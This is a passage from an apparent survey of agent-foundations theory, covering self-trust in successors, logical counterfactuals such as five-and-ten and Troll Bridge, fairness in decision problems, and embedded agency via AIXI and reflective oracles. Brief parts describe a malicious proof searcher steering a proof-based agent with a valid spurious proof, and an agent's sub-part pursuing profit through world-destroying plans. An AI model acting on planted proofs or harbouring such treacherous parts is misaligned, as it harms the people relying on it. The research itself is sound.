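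Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. They assume the policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour that doesn't. The two have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying policy.

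Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and has no later judgement to trust. They want a theorem that obeys what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust its successor even when it can't predict what the successor will do. People trust a modern chess program to win, for example, without being able to predict its moves.

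They then consider an agent that chooses each action separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice but telling it which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it will press red in this one, and it would choose to modify itself to press green both times.

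Demski and colleagues use five assumptions to prove that the agent has no strict preference for self-modification. One is that each self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice. Another, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to value its best choice as highly as if it already knew which choice that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

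There has been some progress since. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, a later paper by Demski no longer treats self-modification as a special action that always works. Instead, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the best choice. If the agent undervalues that choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The paper also argues that the average error shrinks to 0 as the agent learns. The agent can ensure this by trying every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, but that is a bad idea if some of them are disastrous.

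### What would count as overcoming it

It is a theorem that an agent of the kind described can't prove its own theory sound, but people can reasonably disagree about what a solution would have to achieve. Parametric polymorphism solved the problem in 2013 if it is enough for every generation to use the same theory, and Milawa's rule solves it if the successor only has to be as trustworthy as its predecessor. Neither result covers an agent that weighs probabilities and has limited time to think.

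A solution can also allow too much trust. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a button eventually. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to tomorrow's agent. If it trusts that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, it can leave the job. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. Parametric polymorphism avoids it when the goal is to press the button within κ steps, because the agent has to press it now in case κ is 0.

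The most ambitious target is a theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems. In the Manifund funding request *Understanding Trust*, Demski writes that researchers could fully solve the problem for logical inductors without learning much about trust between humans and AI. People often don't know exactly what they value, and they may not share the AI's concepts. Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still working on tiling. He thought AI might soon speed up the work, though possibly too late to matter.

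### Two conjectures for a prover

The first conjecture extends the theorem of Demski and colleagues, which lets a self-modifying action fix the agent's choice at only one other observation. The conjecture is that the agent still never strictly prefers a self-modifying action when such an action can fix its choices at up to k other observations. It assumes finitely many observations and actions, and a finite set of possible worlds that represents the agent's uncertainty about its own choices and estimates. The fairness assumption is extended to match, and the other assumptions stay the same. Demski and colleagues expect that they can loosen the original limit considerably. A prover could either confirm this version or find a finite counterexample.

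A proof would not show that any interesting agent satisfies the assumptions. Together, the assumptions imply that the expected utility of the agent's best action at one observation is at least that of the best pair of actions at that observation and another. But the expected utility of the single action is an average over what the agent might do at the other observation, and an average can equal the maximum only if every term does. So if the agent considers every pair possible, its best action must be equally good whatever it does at the other observation. This excludes the case of the red and green buttons, and most other situations in which an agent would need to trust its later choices.

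The second conjecture is that a repaired version of Ahrenbach's logic is consistent when combined with PA and allowed self-referential sentences about knowledge and belief. The repair starts from the version in which an agent that believes φ cannot know that it fails to know φ. It drops the rule that the agent knows every theorem but keeps the rule that the agent believes every theorem.

A prover could simplify its task by assuming that the agent knows nothing. If Kφ is false for every φ, the axioms about knowledge hold automatically, and only the axioms about belief remain to be checked. The resulting proof could be correct without showing whether an agent that does know something could use the logic to approve a successor. To rule out this shortcut, someone would have to specify what the agent must know, which depends on what the agent needs to establish about its successor before trusting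 it.

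## Logical counterfactuals and their competing definitions

An agent that acts on proofs can reason incorrectly about its own choices as well as its successor's. To choose well, it has to compare what would happen if it took each action, but its code allows only one, so a claim about any other action has a false premise. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so "if I took the other action, I would get nothing" and "if I took the other action, I would get a million dollars" are both true. The problem of logical counterfactuals is to define which of these claims the agent should act on.

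### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) models this as two programs, an agent and a universe, that can refer to each other's code. The universe pays 5 if the agent takes the 5, and 10 if it takes the 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "taking 5 yields x, and taking 10 yields y". If it proves such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

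One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the 10. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0", and let □S mean that PA proves S.

1. Suppose □S.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
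5. So S is true. PA can carry out lines 1 to 4 using the code of the two programs, so PA proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The proof contains no error, and S is true because the agent does take the 5, so more thinking won't help the agent.

If the agent took the $10, it would get $10 and S would be false. So S is true exactly when the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 exactly when PA proves that it does. FairBot satisfies the same equation, p ↔ □p, when it plays itself. The self-fulfilling reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate makes this agent take the $5 instead of the $10.

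*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that the argument confuses "a proof exists" with "the agent's search finds it". This is fair to say of line 2, because a real search has to stop eventually. But Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length fills the gap for this agent if it searches long enough.

A spurious proof can also come from outside the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof, checks it, and takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious proof searcher can steer this agent by sending it a valid but spurious proof. Connecting such an agent to an AI prover would carry the same risk, and a proof assistant wouldn't reject the spurious proof, because it is valid.

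### Proof search that plays chicken

Much of the work on this problem began as an attempt to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), which *Updateless Decision Theory* credits to Wei Dai. A UDT agent looks for the policy it would have wanted to commit to, so it has to work out what would follow from each policy, including those it won't adopt.

Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves any given sentence. The agent then follows three steps:

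1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a number u such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Researchers call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves only truths, the agent never acts on this step, because doing so would make one of PA's theorems false. But the step still blocks spurious proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the universe's code that taking the 10 yields 10. If PA could also prove that taking the 10 yields 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the 10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore finds only the correct values and takes the 10.

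*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have no such step. For each action, these agents try the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves the action yields. Suppose an agent tries 5 first for taking the 5, and 0 first for taking the 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent would keep those two payoffs and take the 5. So by Löb's theorem, the agent takes the 5.

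Benson-Tilsen proved that only one approach guarantees the best available payoff, given just the lists of actions and possible payoffs. The agent has to start every search with the highest possible payoff, or with an infinite payoff that never occurs. It then takes any action it can prove it doesn't take, which amounts to playing chicken. The theorem is useful because it rules out every other search order. But Benson-Tilsen finds playing chicken unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself, and an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule.

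#### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which playing chicken backfires. *Troll Bridge*, an essay on Eisenstat's results, describes an agent that can cross a bridge for a payoff of +10 or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

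Consider an agent that crosses if PA proves that crossing yields +10, and otherwise stays. It plays chicken without an explicit rule, because a proof that it doesn't cross would also prove that crossing yields +10. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can prove each of these steps:

1. Suppose □T, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10. Together with T, this means PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
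3. PA can also verify the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. This shows that □T → T.
5. By Löb's theorem, T.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge, which is defensible because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it is strangely certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

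The agent's refusal to cross is harder to defend in a version with probabilities. The agent now maximizes expected payoff, but crosses at once if it assigns crossing a probability of 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only in that case. If the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove, a similar argument makes it certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It therefore refuses to cross, even though crossing safely would gain it 10 and even if the explosion would lower its payoff by only 0.000001.

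Eisenstat originally used this kind of example against a different definition. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that the real consequences of an action are the ones with much shorter proofs than the alternatives. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the agent gets 5 for one action and, for the other, 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The conjecture picks out a consequence that, intuitively, doesn't follow from the action. A counterexample like this is well suited to proof search, except for the judgement that the consequence is wrong.

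#### Agent simulates predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in a small box, and puts $1,000,000 in a big box only if it predicts that the agent will take the big box alone. The agent then takes either the big box or both. If the predictor works by running the agent's own program, PA can prove that taking only the big box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so Slepnev's agent takes only the big box.

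But suppose the predictor is weaker than the agent. It searches PA proofs only up to a certain length, and fills the big box if it finds a proof that the agent will take that box alone. PA can prove how any finite search turns out, so the agent can in effect simulate the predictor and find out what is in the box. Whatever is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. If PA is sound, the predictor found no proof that the agent would take one box, so the big box is empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a trivial program that always takes only the big box gets $1,000,000.

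A more powerful predictor doesn't always fix this kind of problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a predictor using PA plus a hundred successive consistency axioms still can't always predict what a proof-based agent using plain PA will do.

### Cutting links in a graph

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function, which copies and predictors of the agent may also compute. The agent draws a graph with a node for the function's output and arrows to everything that depends on it. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the output to that action, cuts any arrows leading into the node, and works out the effects. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the function's output, so the agent takes one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory performs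 a similar operation on its physical act, which comes after the prediction, so it takes both boxes.

The calculation is exact once someone has drawn the graph, but the theory has no rule for drawing it. People can test an arrow in a graph of physical causes by intervening on one thing and watching another, but nobody can intervene on a fact of arithmetic. It is fairly clear that an exact copy of the agent should be downstream of the function's output, but much less clear where to put a differently written program that happens to give the same answers, or a predictor that uses a rough psychological profile. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent's "logical control" over something should fall as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how to calculate that control.

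The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint and notes that the theory's proponents list this as its main open question. He also asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this action", which could be true, since such agents are possible. This avoids supposing something impossible, but the agent still has to decide which other facts to hold fixed, such as what the predictor knows about the kind of agent it faces.

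A simpler idea is to ignore the agent's code while evaluating an action and assume only that the agent outputs that action. As a commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* explains, the spurious proof then fails because it relies on the code. But this also restores the sharp boundary between the agent and the world that the problem was meant to avoid. Similarly, a commenter on Slepnev's post argues that replacing the agent wherever it appears in the world requires finding all those places, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

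### Conditioning on the action

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take A, this ratio is 0/0.

Logical inductors, which price mathematical sentences as if they were shares, don't need to be certain about their choices in advance. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that compares the payoffs its inductor expects given each action. He shows that some logical inductors make this agent take $5 instead of $10 forever. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get $0 if it takes the $10. The bet is void when the agent takes the $5, so the trader never loses money and can make the same bet the next day.

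Uncertainty about the agent's hardware doesn't fix this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects disaster if it turns right, because a robot with damaged circuits would do many other stupid things. If that is why it keeps turning left, it makes the same mistake as the agent that takes the 5.

The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action at random with a small probability ε. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the 10 nearly every time, but an agent that tries everything will eventually try something catastrophic. Random actions can also have different consequences from deliberate ones. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer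 can't foresee it or doesn't hold it against the agent, but the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing.

Garrabrant turns this into a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets slightly more for taking the 10 than the 5, but it also gets a large reward if a predictor with exactly the same beliefs expects it to take the 5. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so the agent's choice in exploration rounds doesn't affect the large reward. The agent learns from these rounds that the 10 is better, settles on it, and loses the large reward.

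One can also make a logical inductor stricter, so that it assigns probability 1 to a sentence as soon as someone proves it. A comment under Garrabrant's post says that such an inductor solves the plain five-and-ten problem. But strictness makes the Troll Bridge problem worse. *Troll Bridge* states, but omits the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian argument one day and stop crossing.

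### Impossible worlds

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional holds whatever B is.

This seems wrong for many examples. Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which later mathematicians proved impossible. Daniel Nolan points out that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared, and it seems false to say that they would have cared. Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds and look for the ones most like ours.

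In the five-and-ten problem, one could consider a world where the agent's program outputs 10 and everything else works normally, so the agent gets 10. But there is also an impossible world where the program outputs 10 and the agent gets 0. People find the first world more like ours, but a machine would need a rule for ranking them. The rule also has to limit which logical steps are allowed inside an impossible world. If all the usual steps are allowed, a contradiction implies everything and the worlds become useless, but if none are, nothing follows from the agent's action.

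### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that her theory, infra-Bayesianism, solves Newcomb's problem and the other problems that motivated UDT. She also said that nobody had ever fully formalized UDT. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over that set.

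In Newcomb's problem, the set contains one case where the predictor expects the agent to take one box and one where it expects the agent to take both. Giving the agent an infinite payoff whenever the prediction is wrong rules out, as the worst case, any case that contradicts the agent's choice. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 if the predictor expected that and infinity if it didn't, so the worst case is $1,000,000. Taking both yields $1,000 or infinity, so the worst case is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, without ever having to reason from a false statement about its own code.

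The trick works only if a wrong prediction can be exposed. Suppose the big box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the small box behind when it sees the big one full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the big box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing contradicts the prediction. The worst case is then $1,000 under either policy, and the agent has no reason to prefer the better one. If the predictor occasionally fills the box by mistake, the agent's response to a full box is tested and the trick works again.

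People are still developing this approach. LessWrong lists December 2025 work by Brittany Gelb on formalizing Newcomb-type problems with a variant of infra-Bayesianism. But whoever writes the hypothesis has to specify how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. The theory uses that information well but doesn't derive it from the code of the agent and the predictor, whereas Slepnev's agent tries to.

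### How the definitions do on the test cases

| Definition | Five-and-ten | Troll Bridge | Agent simulates predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof search that plays chicken | Takes 10 (theorem) | Stays (theorem) | Takes both boxes and gets $1,000 (theorem) |
| Cutting links in a graph | Takes 10 (intuition about the graph) | Crosses (intuition) | Takes the big box (intuition) |
| Conditioning a logical inductor | Can take 5 forever; with exploration, nearly always takes 10 (theorems) | Eventually stops crossing (stated without proof) | Loses the large reward in Garrabrant's similar problem (argument in outline) |
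| Impossible worlds | Takes 10 (intuition about similarity) | Crosses (intuition) | No clear verdict |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Takes 10 (theorem, given the obvious hypothesis) | Crosses only if its hypothesis rules out an explosion (theorem) | Takes the big box if its hypothesis ties the prediction to its policy (theorem) |

The two definitions that give the most appealing answers do so only because a person decides what belongs in the graph, or which world is most like ours. An AI prover can't check those answers until someone replaces that judgement with a rule. It could check the theorems, but for infra-Bayesianism that would confirm only what follows from a hypothesis someone chose.

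### What could decide between them

Agreement about test cases would help, but it is limited. Everybody thinks the agent should take the $10, but people disagree about Troll Bridge. One commenter argued that the agent's reasoning there is sane. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe and therefore that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove that. The essay's author replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane, or they might avoid a good move only because making it would seem insane. Both positions are reasonable, so Troll Bridge is a poor test for definitions until people agree on the answer.

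Counterfactuals could also be defined by rules of consistency. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski argues that what an agent expects would happen if it took an action should equal what it expects given that it takes the action. Otherwise, he says, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on overall. This argument supports evidential decision theory, but Demski also thinks that evidential agents get Troll Bridge wrong.

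He therefore suggests that the two expectations should match in real situations but could differ in hypothetical ones. For example, an agent might have both expectations at +10 for crossing. On the assumption that PA proves crossing yields −10, the evidential expectation falls, but the counterfactual one can stay at +10. The agent would then still cross, for a good reason, and the bridge would survive. So □T no longer implies T, and the Löbian argument fails.

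Demski hasn't constructed a theory that works this way, but he lists formal questions that would help, such as which axioms about counterfactuals are compatible with crossing the bridge. His minimal axiom is that if B would happen given an action, and the agent takes that action, then B happens. With a precise list of candidate axioms and a precise agent, a prover could look for a contradiction or a model. That would eliminate some theories, though several incompatible ones might remain.

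### Fair problems and evil problems

A more ambitious way to choose a decision theory is to prove that it gets the best possible outcome on every reasonable problem. The proof needs a definition of "reasonable", because any agent does badly on a problem that penalizes it for its source code. The usual requirement is that a problem be fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides.

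In November 2014 Fallenstein proved a result of this kind for modal UDT, a version of Slepnev's agent in the language of the provability logic GL. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, modal UDT searches for a proof that some action leads to it, and takes the first action it finds. A problem is provably fair if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein showed that for every provably fair problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

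The proof is short. In a fair problem each action has a fixed outcome, so let φ state all of them, such as "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 10". With φ added to PA as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It can't first find a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome. If it did, it would take that action and, because PA plus φ proves only truths, get an outcome that no action yields, which is impossible.

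The simplest form of Troll Bridge is fair by this definition, because whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on the agent. The sentence φ states that crossing yields +10, which implies that PA is consistent. An agent with φ as an axiom crosses. But if the troll instead checks whether PA plus φ is consistent, the same agent refuses to cross.

Fallenstein's theorem is weaker than it sounds. It shows that modal UDT succeeds on provably fair problems when given the right extra knowledge, φ, but φ is a complete list of the correct answers and changes from problem to problem.

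Without such help, no modal decision theory gets the best payoff on every fair problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone described an "evil" problem for each decision theory, and Fallenstein formalized the argument. The evil problem for a theory D pays $5 for whichever action D takes in that same problem and $10 for any other. The definition is circular, but GL's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it makes sense. D gets $5, while a trivial program that always takes one of the other actions gets $10. The problem is provably fair because the payoff depends only on the agent's action.

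This is compatible with the optimality theorem. Adding the right φ to modal UDT's axioms produces a different agent, which solves the original agent's evil problem but has an evil problem of its own.

Tossing a coin that the universe can't see doesn't fully protect D either. The evil problem can reward whichever action D is least likely to take, so D gets the reward at most half the time. A defender of D could say that the rival program wins only because the problem depends on a calculation that D can't finish before it has to act. On that view, an agent following a good theory only has to do as well as any rival whose choice it knows in advance. People would have to accept this new standard for success before a theorem about it could settle anything.

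Most of the argument now depends on how "fair" is defined. By Fallenstein's definition, evil problems are fair, but the version of agent simulates predictor above is not. In that version, two programs that both take the big box can get different amounts if only one has a short proof that it will do so. One could as easily argue the reverse, because an evil problem singles out one theory for a smaller reward, while the weak predictor applies the same test to every program.

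Fairness could also be defined in terms of policies instead of actions. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 after tails. The payment after heads depends on what the agent would do in a different situation, so the game is unfair if payoffs may depend only on the action the agent actually takes, but fair if they may depend on its whole policy. A prover might find optimality theorems for both definitions, and a different decision theory could be optimal under each.

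### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Before the coin toss, a policy of refusing the $10 is worth $500 on average, and a policy of accepting it is worth $5. So an agent that follows UDT refuses, even after it sees tails and knows it will get nothing. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student, argues against building such agents in *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (2025). In his terms, the agent pays a tax in the actual world to benefit worlds that don't exist.

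Wyeth accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would want to become updateless about its future decisions, but he objects to making it updateless from the start. An agent's designers already know a great deal about the actual world, while the agent's initial beliefs may cover an enormous range of possible worlds. An updateless agent would honour bargains with other possible worlds if they looked good under its initial beliefs, even when its designers know those worlds aren't real. Wyeth calls this an alignment failure. He recommends building agents that either can't modify themselves or don't initially want to, so that they keep updating at least until they know more than their designers.

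This is a strong objection to starting from a very broad set of beliefs, but it has less force if the agent's initial beliefs closely match its designers'. Wyeth himself thinks a person attracted to UDT could follow it from a fairly recent set of beliefs. UDT also faces a technical obstacle. It requires an agent to judge policies by its earlier beliefs, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the earlier self could foresee every relevant possibility. Garrabrant adds that logical inductors have no initial set of beliefs they can usefully return to.

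Wyeth also thinks that the real world contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems, so evidential decision theory is good enough in practice. If so, most of the test cases in the table hardly matter to people who build agents. Ordinary reinforcement learners already act without proving anything about their own choices. A troll that punishes exploration can stop such a learner from learning to cross, but one that starts out optimistic crosses, gets +10 and keeps crossing. But Newcomb-like problems could become more common if AI systems often deal with copies of themselves or with others that can predict them.

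Demski describes another view, which he attributes to Eisenstat, that no logical counterfactuals are objectively correct. Probability theory requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, even if people disagree about the probability of rain, and a theory of counterfactuals might need only similar rules. Demski and Garrabrant reply that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how people reliably take the $10. A designer can compare two agents by considering what would happen if each were installed, without supposing anything impossible. But the designer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world still has to find that boundary.

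## Whether embedded agency is one formal problem

Demski and Garrabrant think counterfactuals are troublesome because the agent is part of the world it reasons about. They call this embedded agency, and think it causes several other problems too. If these are all one formal problem, a single good definition would let AI provers work on all of them, but if they only share a cause, each needs its own definition.

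### AIXI and the assumptions that embedding breaks

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent, is the standard picture of an agent outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. At step k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^{−ℓ(q)}

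The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program that might be generating the agent's world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal computer, which runs q on the agent's actions a_1 to a_m.
- The last sum adds up 2^{−ℓ(q)} for every program that would produce the observations o_1 to o_m and the rewards r_1 to r_m. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the final step, m.
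- The alternating "Σ" and "max" signs plan ahead. At each future step, AIXI averages over what the world might send back and assumes that it will then choose the best action.
- "arg max" picks the current action with the highest result.

For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Turning left earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, while turning right earns 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. The average reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI turns left.

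The formula relies on three assumptions that are false for an embedded agent. One is that the agent is outside the world. AIXI's actions enter q from outside, and no q can contain AIXI or another agent like it, because every q is computable and AIXI is not.

AIXI's guarantees also depend on one of its hypotheses being true, which means that some program q generates its world. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store even one complete and accurate model of it.

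Finally, nothing that happens in the world can change the agent's code. If someone opened up a robot running an approximation of AIXI and pulled out a chip, then according to the robot's theory, this would be one more observation, and the robot would go on choosing actions by the same formula.

### Four strands with one cause

Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into four strands:

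- Decision theory concerns how to compare actions when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, and when copies of the agent may be making the same choice.
- Embedded world-models concerns how to reason from inside the world with models that are much smaller than it. This strand includes moving between descriptions at different levels of detail, and changing to a new model without losing track of one's goals.
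- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can build a more intelligent successor that reliably serves its goals, and how the successor can work out what those goals are.
- Subsystem alignment concerns how to stop an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a part that only tries to make money. That part might then propose plans that look profitable but destroy the world to make even more. An agent could also create such a part by accident, while searching through a large set of possible programs.

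"Embedded Agency" calls decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment "different subproblems of the same unified concept", and points out that they are entangled. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts that it can change. A world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, and then it is no longer clear which events count as the agent's output.

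This is good evidence that the strands share a cause, but not that they share a solution. Flying causes both jet lag and lost luggage, for example, but the two need different solutions. A better test is to count how many strands each existing formal model covers.

### An agent that the world computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring proposed the most complete kind of embedding. They began with agents that share memory with their environment, then moved to agents computed entirely by the environment. In the final version, an agent is a string of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the world. Its intelligence is how well things go, averaged over possible worlds, when the world starts with that string in place.

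This puts all four strands into a single problem, finding the highest-scoring string of at most n bits. A string will score lower if it encodes an agent that chooses badly, trusts the wrong successor or contains a treacherous part. The problem also avoids logical counterfactuals, because someone outside the world compares the strings. So if a problem only had to be expressible, embedded agency would have been one formal problem since 2012.

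But the definition doesn't explain what a high-scoring agent is like. One could similarly define perfect chess as whatever the best program of under a million bits plays, and learn nothing about chess. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

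In a 2014 working paper that MIRI announced, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares considered a self-modifying agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. They showed that trust remains a problem for such an agent. In their formal-logic model, a naive agent of this kind can put off an important task forever, as in the procrastination paradox.

### Reflective oracles

Other researchers have kept more of AIXI's structure and tried to let its hypotheses include agents like itself. Game theorists call a version of this the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. Each player assigns probabilities to a set of strategies the others might use and plays a best response to those beliefs. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains these best responses. With such a set, each player gives the others' actual strategies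 some probability and can learn to predict them.

Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. One example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the set of strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. The set of all possible strategies also contains every best response, but it is too large for a player to give each member a positive probability.

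Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano invented in 2015. It answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult the oracle themselves. Asked whether a program outputs a certain symbol with probability above p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (If a program might run forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs.)

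Random answers let a reflective oracle avoid paradox. A program can query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. The reflective oracle says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. The oracle may answer at random only when the probability equals the threshold in the query, as it does here.

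Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies a program can compute with such an oracle include every computable strategy, as well as best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. They also prove that if players who don't know the rules of the game use certain strategies based on Thompson sampling, then in any computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

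The strategies are "limit-computable", which means an ordinary program can print guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell when the guesses are accurate enough. This is a good result by AIXI's standards, but no one could run the strategies in practice.

The theorem took two attempts to get right. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a solution in 2016, but it focused on Thompson sampling in unknown games. According to the 2025 paper, which Leike and Taylor also co-wrote, the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original 1993 problem, which is about players who follow their best response exactly. A prover could have found a gap in the 2016 proof, but someone still had to compare the theorem with the 1993 problem.

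### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single set of programs to predict the whole history, including its own actions. People had often assumed this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its list, so no program in the list can be relied on to predict its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible sequence of actions in a simple world that repeats each action back to the agent as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct responses falls to 0. For the original AIXI's predictor, that probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

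The failure depends on the fact that the predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. For example, it might give the next bit a 30% chance of being 0 and a 50% chance of being 1, leaving 20% for no further output. Dividing by the total turns these into 37.5% and 62.5%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, after this "normalization", the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes.

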